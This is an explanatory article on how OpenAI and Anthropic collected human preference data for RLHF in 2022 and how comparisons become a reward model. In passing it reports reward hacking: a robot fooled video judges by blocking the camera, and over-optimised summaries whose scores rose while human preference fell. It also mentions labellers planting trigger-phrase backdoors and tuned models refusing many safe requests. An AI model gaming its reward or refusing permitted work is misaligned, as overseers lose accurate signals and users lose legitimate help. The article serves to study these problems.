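# Human-labelled reward data for tuning large language models: what was collected, how it became a reward, and what errors in it do

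## What is human-labelled reward data?

Human-labelled reward data consists of people's judgements about the output of an AI system. Developers train a second system to predict these judgements, then use its predictions as the training signal for the first. For large language models, a paid worker usually reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its two best-documented uses are OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), and a similar project at Anthropic, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022).

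Language models need such data because pretraining teaches them only to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large body of internet text. A pretrained model can continue almost any passage plausibly, but a plausible continuation may be useless as an answer. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* gives an example from GPT-3, the pretrained model behind InstructGPT. Given the request "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences", GPT-3 continued with similar requests for explanations of gravity, relativity and the big bang. Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI at the time, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 predicts what would come next if the request were text on a random web page, where one exercise plausibly follows another. InstructGPT instead answered that people went to the moon, took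 pictures of what they saw and sent the pictures back to earth.

### Why people judge answers instead of defining them

Training a model to imitate good answers helps, and OpenAI did it as a first step, but it has limits. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that imitation training does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym, and that it teaches the model to copy poor human examples as well as good ones. According to *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), a system that only imitates people also cannot do significantly better than they do.

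The other obvious approach is to write the goal as a reward function, a program that gives every outcome a number. Reinforcement learning then adjusts a system's behaviour by trial and error to raise that number. This works well for games, which come with a score. Nobody has a formula for a good explanation, and the formulas that exist for text measure quality poorly. ROUGE, a standard automatic measure for summaries, counts how much wording a summary shares with one that a person wrote. Stiennon and colleagues found that it agreed with human judges about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained by imitation, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from a model tuned with human feedback.

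The same difficulty appears in a simpler task, making a simulated robot do a backflip. For OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for this task, a formula that multiplied backward roll by weighted terms for height and movement. The robot did flip, but less elegantly than one that learned from about 900 human choices between pairs of short video clips. Making those choices took less than an hour. Bai and colleagues write that human feedback has the greatest advantage where people have intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate".

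All this relies on judging a task's result being easier than doing the task. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, state this as an assumption. They expect it to hold for many tasks, but note that checking the answer to a yes-or-no question can take as much knowledge as giving it, unless the answer comes with an explanation. Long or difficult tasks can also be hard to judge. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite an experiment in which people with no time limit missed over half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries.

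### From one choice to a tuned model

A prompt is the text given to a language model, and a response is the text it produces. Suppose a labeller, meaning anyone paid to judge responses, reads the moon-landing prompt and two responses. Response A is InstructGPT's sentence about people taking pictures. Response B, made up for illustration, is a livelier account in which three astronauts flew to the moon in a giant rocket in 1969 and all three hopped about on the surface. That last detail is false, because Michael Collins stayed in orbit. The labeller picks A. The prompt, the two responses and the choice make up one comparison, which doesn't include the labeller's reason.

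Ouyang and colleagues turned many such choices into a tuned model in three steps:

1. Labellers wrote good responses to a set of prompts, and GPT-3 trained on these by imitation. The result was the starting policy. "Policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for the system under training, here a language model that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt.
2. Labellers compared responses from the model. The developers used the comparisons to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Training moves the numbers until preferred responses tend to score above rejected ones. (Bai and colleagues call this network a preference model.)
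3. The policy produced responses to further prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring responses more probable, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy.

Steps 2 and 3 can repeat, with new comparisons of the improved policy's responses. Late in their project, Bai and colleagues did this roughly every week. They had no equivalent of step 1 and started from a model they had trained to behave as though its prompt contained a helpful example conversation.

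Tuning uses a reward model because human time is expensive. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) note that reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could pay people to watch. The backflipping robot practised in simulation for about 70 hours but needed less than an hour of human judgement. They estimate that using a reward model cut the human input by a factor of roughly a thousand. The drawback is that nobody reads the individual responses that training rewards in step 3.

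### Which data carry reward information

A tuning project collects several kinds of data, and only some of them say anything about which responses deserve a high score.

| Kind of data | What it contains | Use in the 2022 projects | Reward information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A response that a labeller wrote | Ouyang and colleagues trained the starting policy on it | Indirect: it shows a good response but ranks nothing |
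| Comparison | A prompt, two responses and a choice | Both groups trained their reward models on it | Yes, but only relative |
| Absolute rating | A score for one response, such as 1 to 7 | Ouyang and colleagues used it to evaluate models | Yes, though neither group trained its reward model on it |
| Unlabelled prompt | A request, with no judgement attached | Ouyang and colleagues used it in step 3 | None |

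A reward model's scores are only relative. Adding ten to every score would not change the choices the model predicts, so a score of 2 means nothing on its own. Ouyang and colleagues therefore chose a zero point, shifting the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero.

Researchers have often collected comparisons instead of absolute ratings, even though ratings seem to carry more information, because people struggle to rate consistently. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that people found it hard to make consistent fine distinctions when asked for a number, and that comparisons were almost as useful as ratings in tests on artificial tasks. Christiano and colleagues also found that human judges had trouble giving consistent ratings. In their tests with simulated judges, comparisons worked much better than ratings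 on the robot tasks, while neither format was consistently better on Atari games. Google's LaMDA chatbot did use absolute ratings.

Bai and colleagues let labellers comparing responses indicate how strongly they preferred one, then discarded the weakest preferences and treated the rest as plain choices of equal weight. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, Lambert says almost everyone does this, training on pairs marked "chosen" and "rejected" and keeping any ratings separate.

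Unlabelled prompts contain no human judgements, but they determine which requests the policy is trained on, and so where faults in the reward model can affect the policy's behaviour.

### The chain from wants to policy

The procedure approximates what people want in stages. Labellers judge responses on people's behalf, the dataset records their choices, the reward model learns to predict the recorded choices, and the policy learns from those predictions. Errors can enter at each step, and each later stage uses only the previous stage's output directly.

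The first step is from what a user wants to what a labeller judges to be better. A parent who typed the moon-landing prompt probably wanted something true that a child would enjoy, but the labeller has to guess that from the prompt alone. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their labellers' preferences also depended on the written instructions, on who gave them, and on the fact that this was a paid job. A labeller who has never heard of Collins may well choose B. If most labellers would do the same, the error is systematic, meaning that many labels are wrong in the same direction and collecting more does not average the error out. Bai and colleagues, for example, found that labellers often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work. Casper and colleagues conclude that a reward model learns what wins approval, and that a policy can exploit any difference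 between that and what is good. Two labellers can also disagree at this step without either making a mistake, because one may value accuracy more and the other charm.

Some errors occur when a labeller records a judgement. A labeller can prefer A but click B by mistake, or stop paying attention after many comparisons. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such errors by assuming a 10% chance that a judge answers at random, which would reverse the true preference in about one comparison in twenty. The proportion of reversed preferences is the flip rate. Labellers can also corrupt the data deliberately. Casper and colleagues describe a labeller who plants a hidden behaviour in the model by marking harmful responses as better whenever a certain trigger phrase appears.

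The reward model then has to score responses that no labeller saw. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted about 72% of choices by the labellers whose data they were trained on, and about 70% of choices by other labellers. Those figures are close to the rate at which the labellers agreed with one another, which was about 73%. But a reward model can also add its own errors. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits that improved summaries. When an edit also shortened the summary, human judges preferred the improved version 76% of the time, while the larger of two reward models scored it higher only 63% of the time. The learned objective, which is the scoring function this stage produces, was therefore more biased towards longer summaries than the human judges were.

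Training the policy makes such faults matter more, because it reinforces any response that scores well, including those that score well by mistake. Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies against one reward model, optimising some more strongly than others. Labellers found that light optimisation improved the summaries. Stronger optimisation made them worse even as their predicted quality kept rising, and eventually the scores were inversely related to human preference, an effect called over-optimisation. In an early robotics experiment at OpenAI, an error in the human judgements carried through to the policy's behaviour. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping to the people judging the video.

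Some later methods replace part of this process. An AI system can judge responses and record its choices in place of people, but a reward model still has to predict those choices. An automatic check, such as a test that a program must pass, can replace both the human labelling and the reward model.

### Before 2022

Casper and colleagues trace the idea of human-labelled reward data to revealed preference theory in economics, which infers people's goals from their behaviour. Researchers had trained small systems on human ratings and rankings for years before Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, scaled the approach up to deep neural networks in 2017. Their judges compared clips of the system's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. Simulated robots trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. With 5,500 comparisons, the system matched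 or beat ordinary training on some Atari games, but it never got past the first level of Qbert.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language in 2019, using GPT-2. For style, 5,000 judgements, each a choice of the best of four continuations, were enough for people to prefer the tuned model's text to the original model's 86% of the time. Summaries went less well. After 60,000 judgements the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, yet labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones, by 96% to 4% on Reddit posts. The researchers disagreed with the labellers about the summaries' quality. They suspected that labellers were checking for copying as a quick way to confirm accuracy, which would place the fault in the human judgements.

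Stiennon and colleagues tried to repair that link in 2020. They wrote detailed instructions, answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room, and tracked how often labellers agreed with researchers. The rate reached 77%, compared with 73% among the researchers. People preferred the resulting model's summaries of Reddit posts to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had trained by imitation alone. The team warned that a good summary is fairly easy to define, and that tasks on which people disagree about the right behaviour would need much more care. The two 2022 projects took on such tasks. Ouyang and colleagues worked with whatever OpenAI's customers typed in, and Bai and colleagues worked with open-ended conversation, including attempts to provoke harmful replies.

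## What did OpenAI and Anthropic collect in 2022?

OpenAI and Anthropic both needed people to judge answers to almost any request. OpenAI tested candidates, hired a small team, and had it rank responses to requests that came mostly from customers. Anthropic asked a larger, more loosely managed group to chat with its models and pick one of two replies at every turn.

### OpenAI's labellers

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. They kept the team small so that researchers could stay in close contact with people who were doing the work full-time. Customers' requests could touch on controversial subjects, so the researchers wanted people who would notice harmful text and who understood what different groups find offensive. They tested candidates in four ways:

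1. Researchers marked a set of prompts and responses for anything that could arouse strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual, violent or political text. They then checked how often the candidate marked the same items.
2. Candidates ranked several responses to the same customer prompt by overall quality, and researchers compared these rankings with their own.
3. Candidates wrote responses to a few prompts on sensitive subjects, where a good reply needed some nuance. Researchers scored each reply from 1 to 7.
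4. Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire people by demographic group, so it used these answers to build a team that covered many groups between them.

The rough pass marks were 75% agreement on the first two tests and 6 out of 7 on the third. The final selection was still subjective, because the fourth test had no right answer. In the first three, the researchers' own judgement was the standard, so the screening favoured people who already saw borderline cases much as the researchers did. As a check, the researchers hired a second group from the same suppliers without screening. This group, which produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the main team did.

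Ouyang and colleagues' demographic data on their labellers come from a voluntary, anonymous survey with 19 replies, so each respondent accounts for about five percentage points. Half of the respondents were men and 44% were women. About three quarters were under 35, and almost nine in ten had a university degree. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and seven other countries had one respondent each. Ouyang and colleagues describe the group as mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia, which is true only if Bangladesh counts as Southeast Asia.

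Researchers trained new labellers, wrote instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. In a companion survey, also with 19 replies, everyone agreed that the instructions were clear, 17 thought the pay was fair and six found the work repetitive.

### The prompts OpenAI used

The project used three sets of prompts for training, and labellers did something different with each.

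| Training set | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers | What labellers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written response |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Nearly 36,000 further prompts went into validation sets, which the researchers used to check models during development.

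Labellers had to write the first prompts because customers of the original GPT-3 seldom typed instructions. Some prompts could be on any subject, as long as the tasks varied. Others combined an instruction with several worked examples, and a third kind was based on uses that people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT model on this material and offered it to customers in early 2021. Customers did type instructions to that model, and their prompts supplied most of the later data.

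The figure of 11,295 overstates how many separate tasks the labellers wrote. An instruction such as "Give the sentiment for a tweet" came with several example tweets and their answers. The researchers turned one such set into several training items, each with a different tweet left for the model to label. Partly because of these items, the median demonstration for labeller-written prompts was only 18 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one).

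The customers' prompts came from the Playground, a web page where people could try out OpenAI's models. The researchers left out prompts from products built on those models because informed consent was easier to get on the Playground, where a message told users that OpenAI might train on what they typed. They removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, kept at most about 200 from any one organisation, and filtered personal information out of the training sets.

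Almost 46% of the customers' prompts were requests for a piece of writing. Another 12% were open questions, 11% were requests for ideas and 8% were conversations. Summarising and classifying, which are common tasks in public research datasets, made up only about 4% each. Researchers wrote the paper's example prompts to resemble real ones. One is a request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career, and another is just the words "start with where". Labellers marked about 8% of the reward-model training prompts as ambiguous, though they did not check every prompt for this.

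A language-detection program classed about 96% of the dataset as English. Ouyang and colleagues think the true share may be 99% or more, because the program made mistakes. The rest included prompts in more than 20 languages. Labellers had instructions to skip anything they lacked the expertise for, but some used a translation service for simple requests in a language they didn't speak.

### How OpenAI's labellers ranked responses

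For each prompt in the reward-model set, a labeller saw between four and nine responses. Most came from models that had trained by imitation alone, and some from models that reinforcement learning had already tuned. The labeller first took the responses one at a time, giving each an overall quality score from 1 to 7 and answering yes-or-no questions about it:

- Did it fail to follow the instruction, or break a constraint in the prompt?
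- Did it make up facts?
- Would it be inappropriate from a customer assistant?
- Did it contain sexual or violent content, or denigrate a protected class?
- Did it give harmful advice, or encourage (or fail to discourage) violence, abuse, terrorism or self-harm?
- Did it express an opinion or a moral judgement?

A second screen then showed all the responses together, and the labeller put them in order from best to worst. Only this ranking went into the reward model's training data. If a labeller noted that a response contained made-up facts but still ranked it first, the reward model was trained to score it above the others.

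Ranking is a quick way to produce comparisons. When a labeller ranks K responses without ties, every pair has a winner, which gives K(K − 1)/2 comparisons. Four responses give 6 and nine give 36, so the 33,207 training prompts could yield from about 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons without ties. The actual number was lower than the rankings would have given without ties, because the interface encouraged labellers to mark similar responses as tied and the researchers dropped ties before training.

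Many of these comparisons are not independent of each other. To save money, OpenAI had only one labeller judge most of them. If that person misread the prompt, up to 36 comparisons could be wrong together. The researchers found that comparisons from the same ranking were strongly correlated, and they had to adjust the training procedure to allow for this. The 33,000 rankings are therefore a better measure of how much separate human judgement the dataset contains than the several hundred thousand comparisons.

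For about 80% of the reward-model prompts, labellers judged answers to requests that customers had written. The researchers asked them to infer what the customer had wanted and to skip the prompt if this was very unclear. Labellers could not see where the response would appear or who would read it. The researchers at first asked them whether a response was "potentially harmful", but without that context, answering required too much guessing about how someone might use the response, so the researchers replaced the question with the narrower ones above.

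The labelling instructions changed during the project. Ouyang and colleagues published the version for the final evaluations, which put truthfulness and harmlessness first, whereas labellers producing the training data had put helpfulness first. By the final evaluations, the guidance had become detailed. Labellers were told to reward clear language and answers to the question a user meant to ask, and not to assume that "football" means the American game. If a question rested on a false premise, the response should correct it. In borderline cases, labellers were to consider which response they would rather get from a customer assistant.

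### "Who are we aligning to?"

Ouyang and colleagues define aligning a model as making it act as people intend, and they describe several groups whose intentions shaped the result. The labellers wrote the demonstrations and ranked the outputs. The researchers wrote the labellers' instructions and settled doubtful cases in the chat room, so the data also reflect their preferences and, through them, OpenAI's. Customers decided what the prompts were about, but their interests can differ from those of the people who use their products. The paper gives the example of a business that wants its users to spend as much time as possible on its platform.

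The customer base also leaned towards OpenAI employees' own networks. For most of the project, people could use OpenAI's models only after joining a waiting list, and the earliest names on it came from employees.

The researchers claim only to have shown that the method can align a model with one particular group of people for one particular use. They do not argue that any of the groups described above is the right source of preferences, and they think no model could suit everyone. They suggest training models that can adopt the preferences of different groups, or giving more weight to labellers from a minority group when a text particularly affects that group. However, most comparisons had only one label, so the dataset could not show where such groups disagreed.

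### Anthropic's labellers

Bai and colleagues began with Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do small tasks and are paid for each one. They invited workers in the United States who held the site's "Masters" qualification. They also tried the general and international pools, where the work looked considerably worse in spot-checks, but they did not study the difference systematically.

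Anthropic let labellers start work without testing them first, then reviewed the most productive, roughly 20 people who had supplied about 80% of the data. The researchers read these people's conversations and invited those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied to continue. They did not check whether the labellers had chosen the better responses. Bai and colleagues conjectured that people who write well and hold interesting conversations probably also judge responses well, and they considered writing easier to spot-check than choices. In a later comparison, the labellers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

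Anthropic also hired people through Upwork, and eventually had a regular team of about 30, around half from Upwork and half from MTurk. The MTurk workers produced about 80% of the data. They took on more tasks, and being paid per task gave them a reason to work quickly, while the Upwork labellers were paid by the hour. A second, larger group from MTurk worked less regularly and mostly tried to provoke harmful replies. Anthropic aimed to pay everyone well above California's minimum wage. It raised the fee for tasks with slower models and often paid bonuses to MTurk workers who ran into technical problems.

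Anthropic's researchers also tried more formal quality control. The usual method is to have experts label a small set of items, mix those items into everyone's work, and compare each labeller's answers with the experts'. This was hard to do because every conversation was different and the models kept changing. Anthropic then had labellers review one another's conversations. This did not work well either, partly because people who discussed difficult subjects got lower agreement scores even when their conversations were good. Skill at reviewing also did not predict the quality of a labeller's own conversations, as judged by the researchers' spot-checks. The project ended up relying on its informal methods. Bai and colleagues hoped that a large, varied dataset would be about as useful as a smaller one with stricter checks.

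Anthropic's demographic survey got replies from 28 people on the regular team, nearly all of its members, and from 115 people in the larger group. Of those 28, 15 were men and 13 were women, 19 were white, 20 had a college or graduate degree, and nobody was over 54. The larger group was older and less varied in ethnicity, with 94 of the 115 respondents describing themselves as white.

### Conversations and choices at Anthropic

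A labeller at Anthropic typed a chat message and saw two replies, either from the same model or from two different ones. The labeller chose one, and the conversation continued from that reply. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. The prompt for each comparison was the whole conversation up to that point.

Anthropic's labellers judged replies to their own requests, so they knew what the requests meant. This avoided one source of error in OpenAI's data. But the labellers often had no real need for the answer. Someone who asks about the moon landing to complete a task may be less careful about the facts than a parent who has to explain it to a child.

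Anthropic collected two sets of comparisons. For the helpfulness set, labellers asked for advice, information or help with any text-only task, and chose the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness set, they did red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. They tried to get the model to help with something harmful, such as planning a bank robbery, or to use offensive language. They then picked the more harmful reply, and in training the other reply counted as the better one. Bai and colleagues later advised others to have labellers choose the better reply instead. The researchers warned their labellers that they might see upsetting material, and often invited them to switch to the helpfulness task.

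The researchers mostly left "helpful" and "harmful" for labellers to define, but they gave practical advice, including some worked examples in the longer instructions for the helpfulness task. In one, the user asks the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta. A reply that quotes $317 for a flight on October 8th is terrible, because the model can't know current prices or the user's dates. In the best reply, the model admits this and gives a rough estimate of a few hundred dollars. In another example, about introducing a dog to a cat, the researchers reject a reply in which the model mentions its son Cody, an expert on animals. They also warned labellers that models often invent web links, but labellers still often chose replies with dead links.

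Regular labellers received further suggestions in a group chat, such as asking for the same text in different styles, or asking why machine screws are important when cooking pasta to see whether the model would contradict them.

Labellers chose between two replies by pressing one of a row of buttons, which also recorded how strong their preference was. They were told to press a button near the middle when the replies were equally good or bad, especially if both had serious problems. Discarding the weakest preferences should therefore have removed many comparisons from the helpfulness set in which neither reply was acceptable.

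### Three rounds of data

Anthropic collected its data in three rounds, with better models each time.

| Round | Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The highest-scoring of several replies, usually 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | Models tuned by reinforcement learning | 22,000 | 0 |

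In the second round, a reward model trained on the first round's data scored each batch of replies, and labellers saw only the highest-scoring ones. Bai and colleagues call this rejection sampling, also known as best-of-N. The third round lasted about five weeks, and the models changed weekly. The researchers often ran several versions at once, because reinforcement learning tends to make a model's replies more alike. In this round, some labellers could also edit a reply, and the dataset recorded the edited version as better than the original. These pairs made up less than 10% of the round's comparisons.

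Altogether this makes about 162,000 comparisons, of which 73% concern helpfulness. At about four comparisons per conversation, they come from some 40,000 conversations.

The later rounds were meant to teach the reward model to tell good replies from very good ones, which a dataset of mediocre replies cannot do. To test whether this worked, Bai and colleagues tuned one policy with 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from the first round and another with about 15,000 from each of the three rounds, keeping all other settings the same. Labellers clearly preferred the second policy, and because the two datasets were about the same size, the improvement did not come from having more data. The source of the replies may not fully explain the improvement, because the researchers think the quality of their labellers probably also improved during the project.

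For the reinforcement learning step, Anthropic reused 137,000 prompts from the first two rounds, without their labels. It generated another 369,000 by giving a language model about ten good human messages at a time and having it write similar ones. The model therefore wrote almost three quarters of the prompts Anthropic used to train its policy, whereas all of OpenAI's came from customers.

### The two collections side by side

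| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers | About 40 contractors | About 30 regular labellers, and a larger group mainly for red-teaming |
| Hired through | Upwork and Scale AI | MTurk and Upwork |
| Selected for | Agreement with researchers and skill with sensitive text | Sophisticated and varied conversations |
| Who wrote the prompts for comparisons | Customers (80%) and labellers (20%) | Labellers |
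| Task | Rank 4 to 9 responses | Choose one of 2 replies at each turn |
| Size of the reward data | 33,207 ranked training prompts | About 162,000 comparisons |
| Close calls | Ties dropped | Weakest preferences dropped |
| Harmful requests | In the same set as other prompts | In a separate set, where labellers picked the worse reply |
| Prompts for reinforcement learning | 31,144 from customers | 137,000 from the conversations and 369,000 from a language model |
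| Comparisons made public | No | Yes |

### The public dataset and its later use

OpenAI released samples of its models' output on public benchmarks, but not the customers' prompts or the labellers' rankings. Anthropic released its helpfulness comparisons with the paper and said it would release the harmlessness comparisons later. Both sets are now public in a dataset called hh-rlhf, where "hh" stands for "helpful and harmless".

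Bai and colleagues argue that data for aligning language models should be a public good. They accept that a language model can do harm in the wrong hands, but see no similar danger in data for making models behave well. Companies may refuse to share their data because it comes from users and is private, so Bai and colleagues propose keeping alignment data separate from commercial data. They also suggest that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could collect a high-quality set of preferences, so that private companies would not be the only ones to decide how AI systems should behave.

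Researchers have used hh-rlhf widely. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) counted more than 1,000 citations of the original paper and more than 200 models trained on the data. They also read 100 of the most relevant papers that cite it and found that fewer than half were about safety. Most used the dataset as a benchmark for methods of training on human preferences, or cited it only as background. Any faults in the labels can therefore affect research that has nothing to do with harmful requests. The dataset is still in circulation, and an August 2026 entry on the Indian government data portal AIKosh, *Anthropic HH-RLHF*, lists it under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial.

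Chehbouni and colleagues also examined the contents. Anthropic had not defined harm, and labellers' ideas of it varied widely. Some asked about violent crime, while others asked what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup. The researchers then read 4,200 of the replies marked as the better of two in the harmlessness set. The model refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful in only 11.8% of them. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by misunderstanding the request or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and were marked as better because the alternative was worse. These figures are approximate because the researchers sorted the replies themselves and only one person judged each.

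The labels can be correct despite these results, because a comparison records only which reply is less harmful, and both may be harmful. Problems arise when developers treat the winning reply as a good one. A common method first trains a model to imitate the winning replies, then uses the comparisons. Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small, older models this way. With the helpfulness data alone, the models refused at most 0.13% of safe requests in a standard test. With the full dataset, they refused between 16% and 34%, and the researchers noticed more replies in which a model apologised for not understanding the question.

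## How do comparisons become a reward?

A ranking orders responses without scoring them, but reinforcement learning requires a score for every response, including those no labeller has seen. The two 2022 projects solved this in much the same way. They treated the labels as choices between two responses, assumed that each choice depends on the difference between the responses' hidden scores, and trained a network to estimate those scores.

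### From a ranking to comparisons

A ranking of K responses gives K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, because each response pairs with K − 1 others and K(K − 1) counts every pair twice. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their comparisons together and trained on each one separately, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, fitting its training data at the expense of new cases. It overfitted because the same responses kept recurring. In a ranking of nine, each response appears in eight comparisons, so one pass over the data trains the network on the same text eight times.

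The researchers therefore kept all the comparisons from one prompt together as a single element of a batch, the group of examples a network processes before each adjustment. A batch held 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons. The network scored each response once and used that score in all the response's comparisons. This saved computing time, and the reward model became much better at predicting choices it had not trained on. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, was averaged over each ranking's comparisons, so a ranking of nine responses had no more weight than a ranking of four, and a prompt that a labeller misread counted as one bad example instead of up to 36.

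### The Bradley–Terry model

Both groups related choices to scores through the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It also suits sports, where it can rank teams from the results of their matches. Here the competitors are responses. If r(A) is the score of response A, the probability that a labeller prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

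where exp(r) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power r. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores, which equals the natural logarithm of the odds. If 75% of labellers prefer A, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap is ln 3, or about 1.1.

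Bai and colleagues also express these gaps in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings. A difference of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1, so a gap of one unit in reward-model score equals 400/ln 10, or about 174, Elo points.

| Labellers who prefer A | Odds | Score gap | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 | 70 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 | 191 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 | 382 |
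| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 | 798 |

The formula makes assumptions about labellers that the early RLHF papers did not state, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out. In its account, every response has a fixed true score. Each labeller perceives that score with some personal bias added, and picks whichever response seems better. The difference between a labeller's biases on the two responses varies at random, following a bell-shaped curve, the logistic distribution, that is the same for every pair. Using a normal distribution instead gives a similar model that Thurstone proposed in 1927.

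The Bradley–Terry model therefore treats all disagreement as random variation around one true score. If a quarter of labellers choose B, the model does not distinguish between those who clicked the wrong button, those who missed the error about Michael Collins and those who cared more about charm.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists further limits. The model cannot represent a tie, which is one reason to drop ties from the data. The model also assumes that if most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, then most prefer A to C. Real preferences sometimes form a circle, which no set of scores can reproduce.

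The Plackett–Luce model handles a ranking without breaking it into pairs. It treats the ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all K responses, then the best of those left, and so on. With two responses it is identical to the Bradley–Terry model.

### Deriving the loss

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Reversing the sign turns the task into finding a minimum, and dividing by the number of comparisons, n, gives an average:

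loss = −(1/n) × the sum of log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all comparisons

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression, the standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, applied to differences in reward. It is still the default way to train a reward model on pairs, according to *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026).

For a single comparison, the loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal. It falls to 0.29 if the preferred response scores 1.1 higher than the other, and rises to 1.39 if it scores 1.1 lower. Training on a comparison raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's. The strength of this push is one minus the probability the model gave to the recorded choice, so it is greatest when the model considered that choice unlikely.

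Suppose four labellers compare A and B, and three choose A. At a gap of 1.1, the model gives A a 75% chance of being chosen. Each of the three choices for A widens the gap with a strength of 0.25, and the one choice for B narrows it with a strength of 0.75. These effects cancel out, so the gap stays at 1.1 and the model's prediction matches the labellers' split. With only one comparison, there would be no opposing choice to limit the gap, and the loss would keep falling as the gap grew. Lambert later corrected a course slide that had derived the loss from one comparison, because training covers a whole dataset.

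In practice, four labellers rarely judge the same pair. Sun and colleagues note that most responses in this kind of data appear in only one comparison, far too few to estimate a separate score for each response. They contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare chatbots, which had more than 1.7 million comparisons across 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model.

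A reward model gets around the shortage by calculating the score from the text of the prompt and response. What it learns from one comparison carries over to similar responses, so it can score new text, but a wrong label can also change the scores of responses the labeller never saw.

### The networks that produce the scores

Both groups built their reward models from language models. Ouyang and colleagues replaced the final layer, which predicts the next token, with one that produces a single number. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to train all their policies, the largest of which had 175 billion. A reward model with 175 billion parameters could sometimes predict labellers' choices better, but its training was less stable and it needed much more computing power.

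Anthropic trained reward models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. It trained them first on comparisons made from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, and then on the labellers' comparisons. Both companies made only one pass through the labellers' comparisons, to limit overfitting.

More data improved accuracy, but slowly. Bai and colleagues fitted a formula to their helpfulness results in which accuracy rises with the logarithm of both the number of comparisons and the number of parameters. According to the formula, doubling the comparisons improves accuracy about twice as much as doubling the parameters.

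### What the scores leave out

Because the loss depends only on differences between scores, researchers have to choose the zero point. Ouyang and colleagues used the labellers' demonstrations to set it. To compare reward models, Bai and colleagues subtracted each model's average score on a fixed set of several thousand samples. A third option, in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), is to require all the scores to add up to zero.

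The comparisons leave even more undetermined than this, because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes no predicted choice, and that this amount can differ between prompts. If a poem scores 3 and the answer to a sum scores 1, the labels alone do not establish that the poem is the better response to its prompt. How the network generalises from one text to another determines what the labels leave open.

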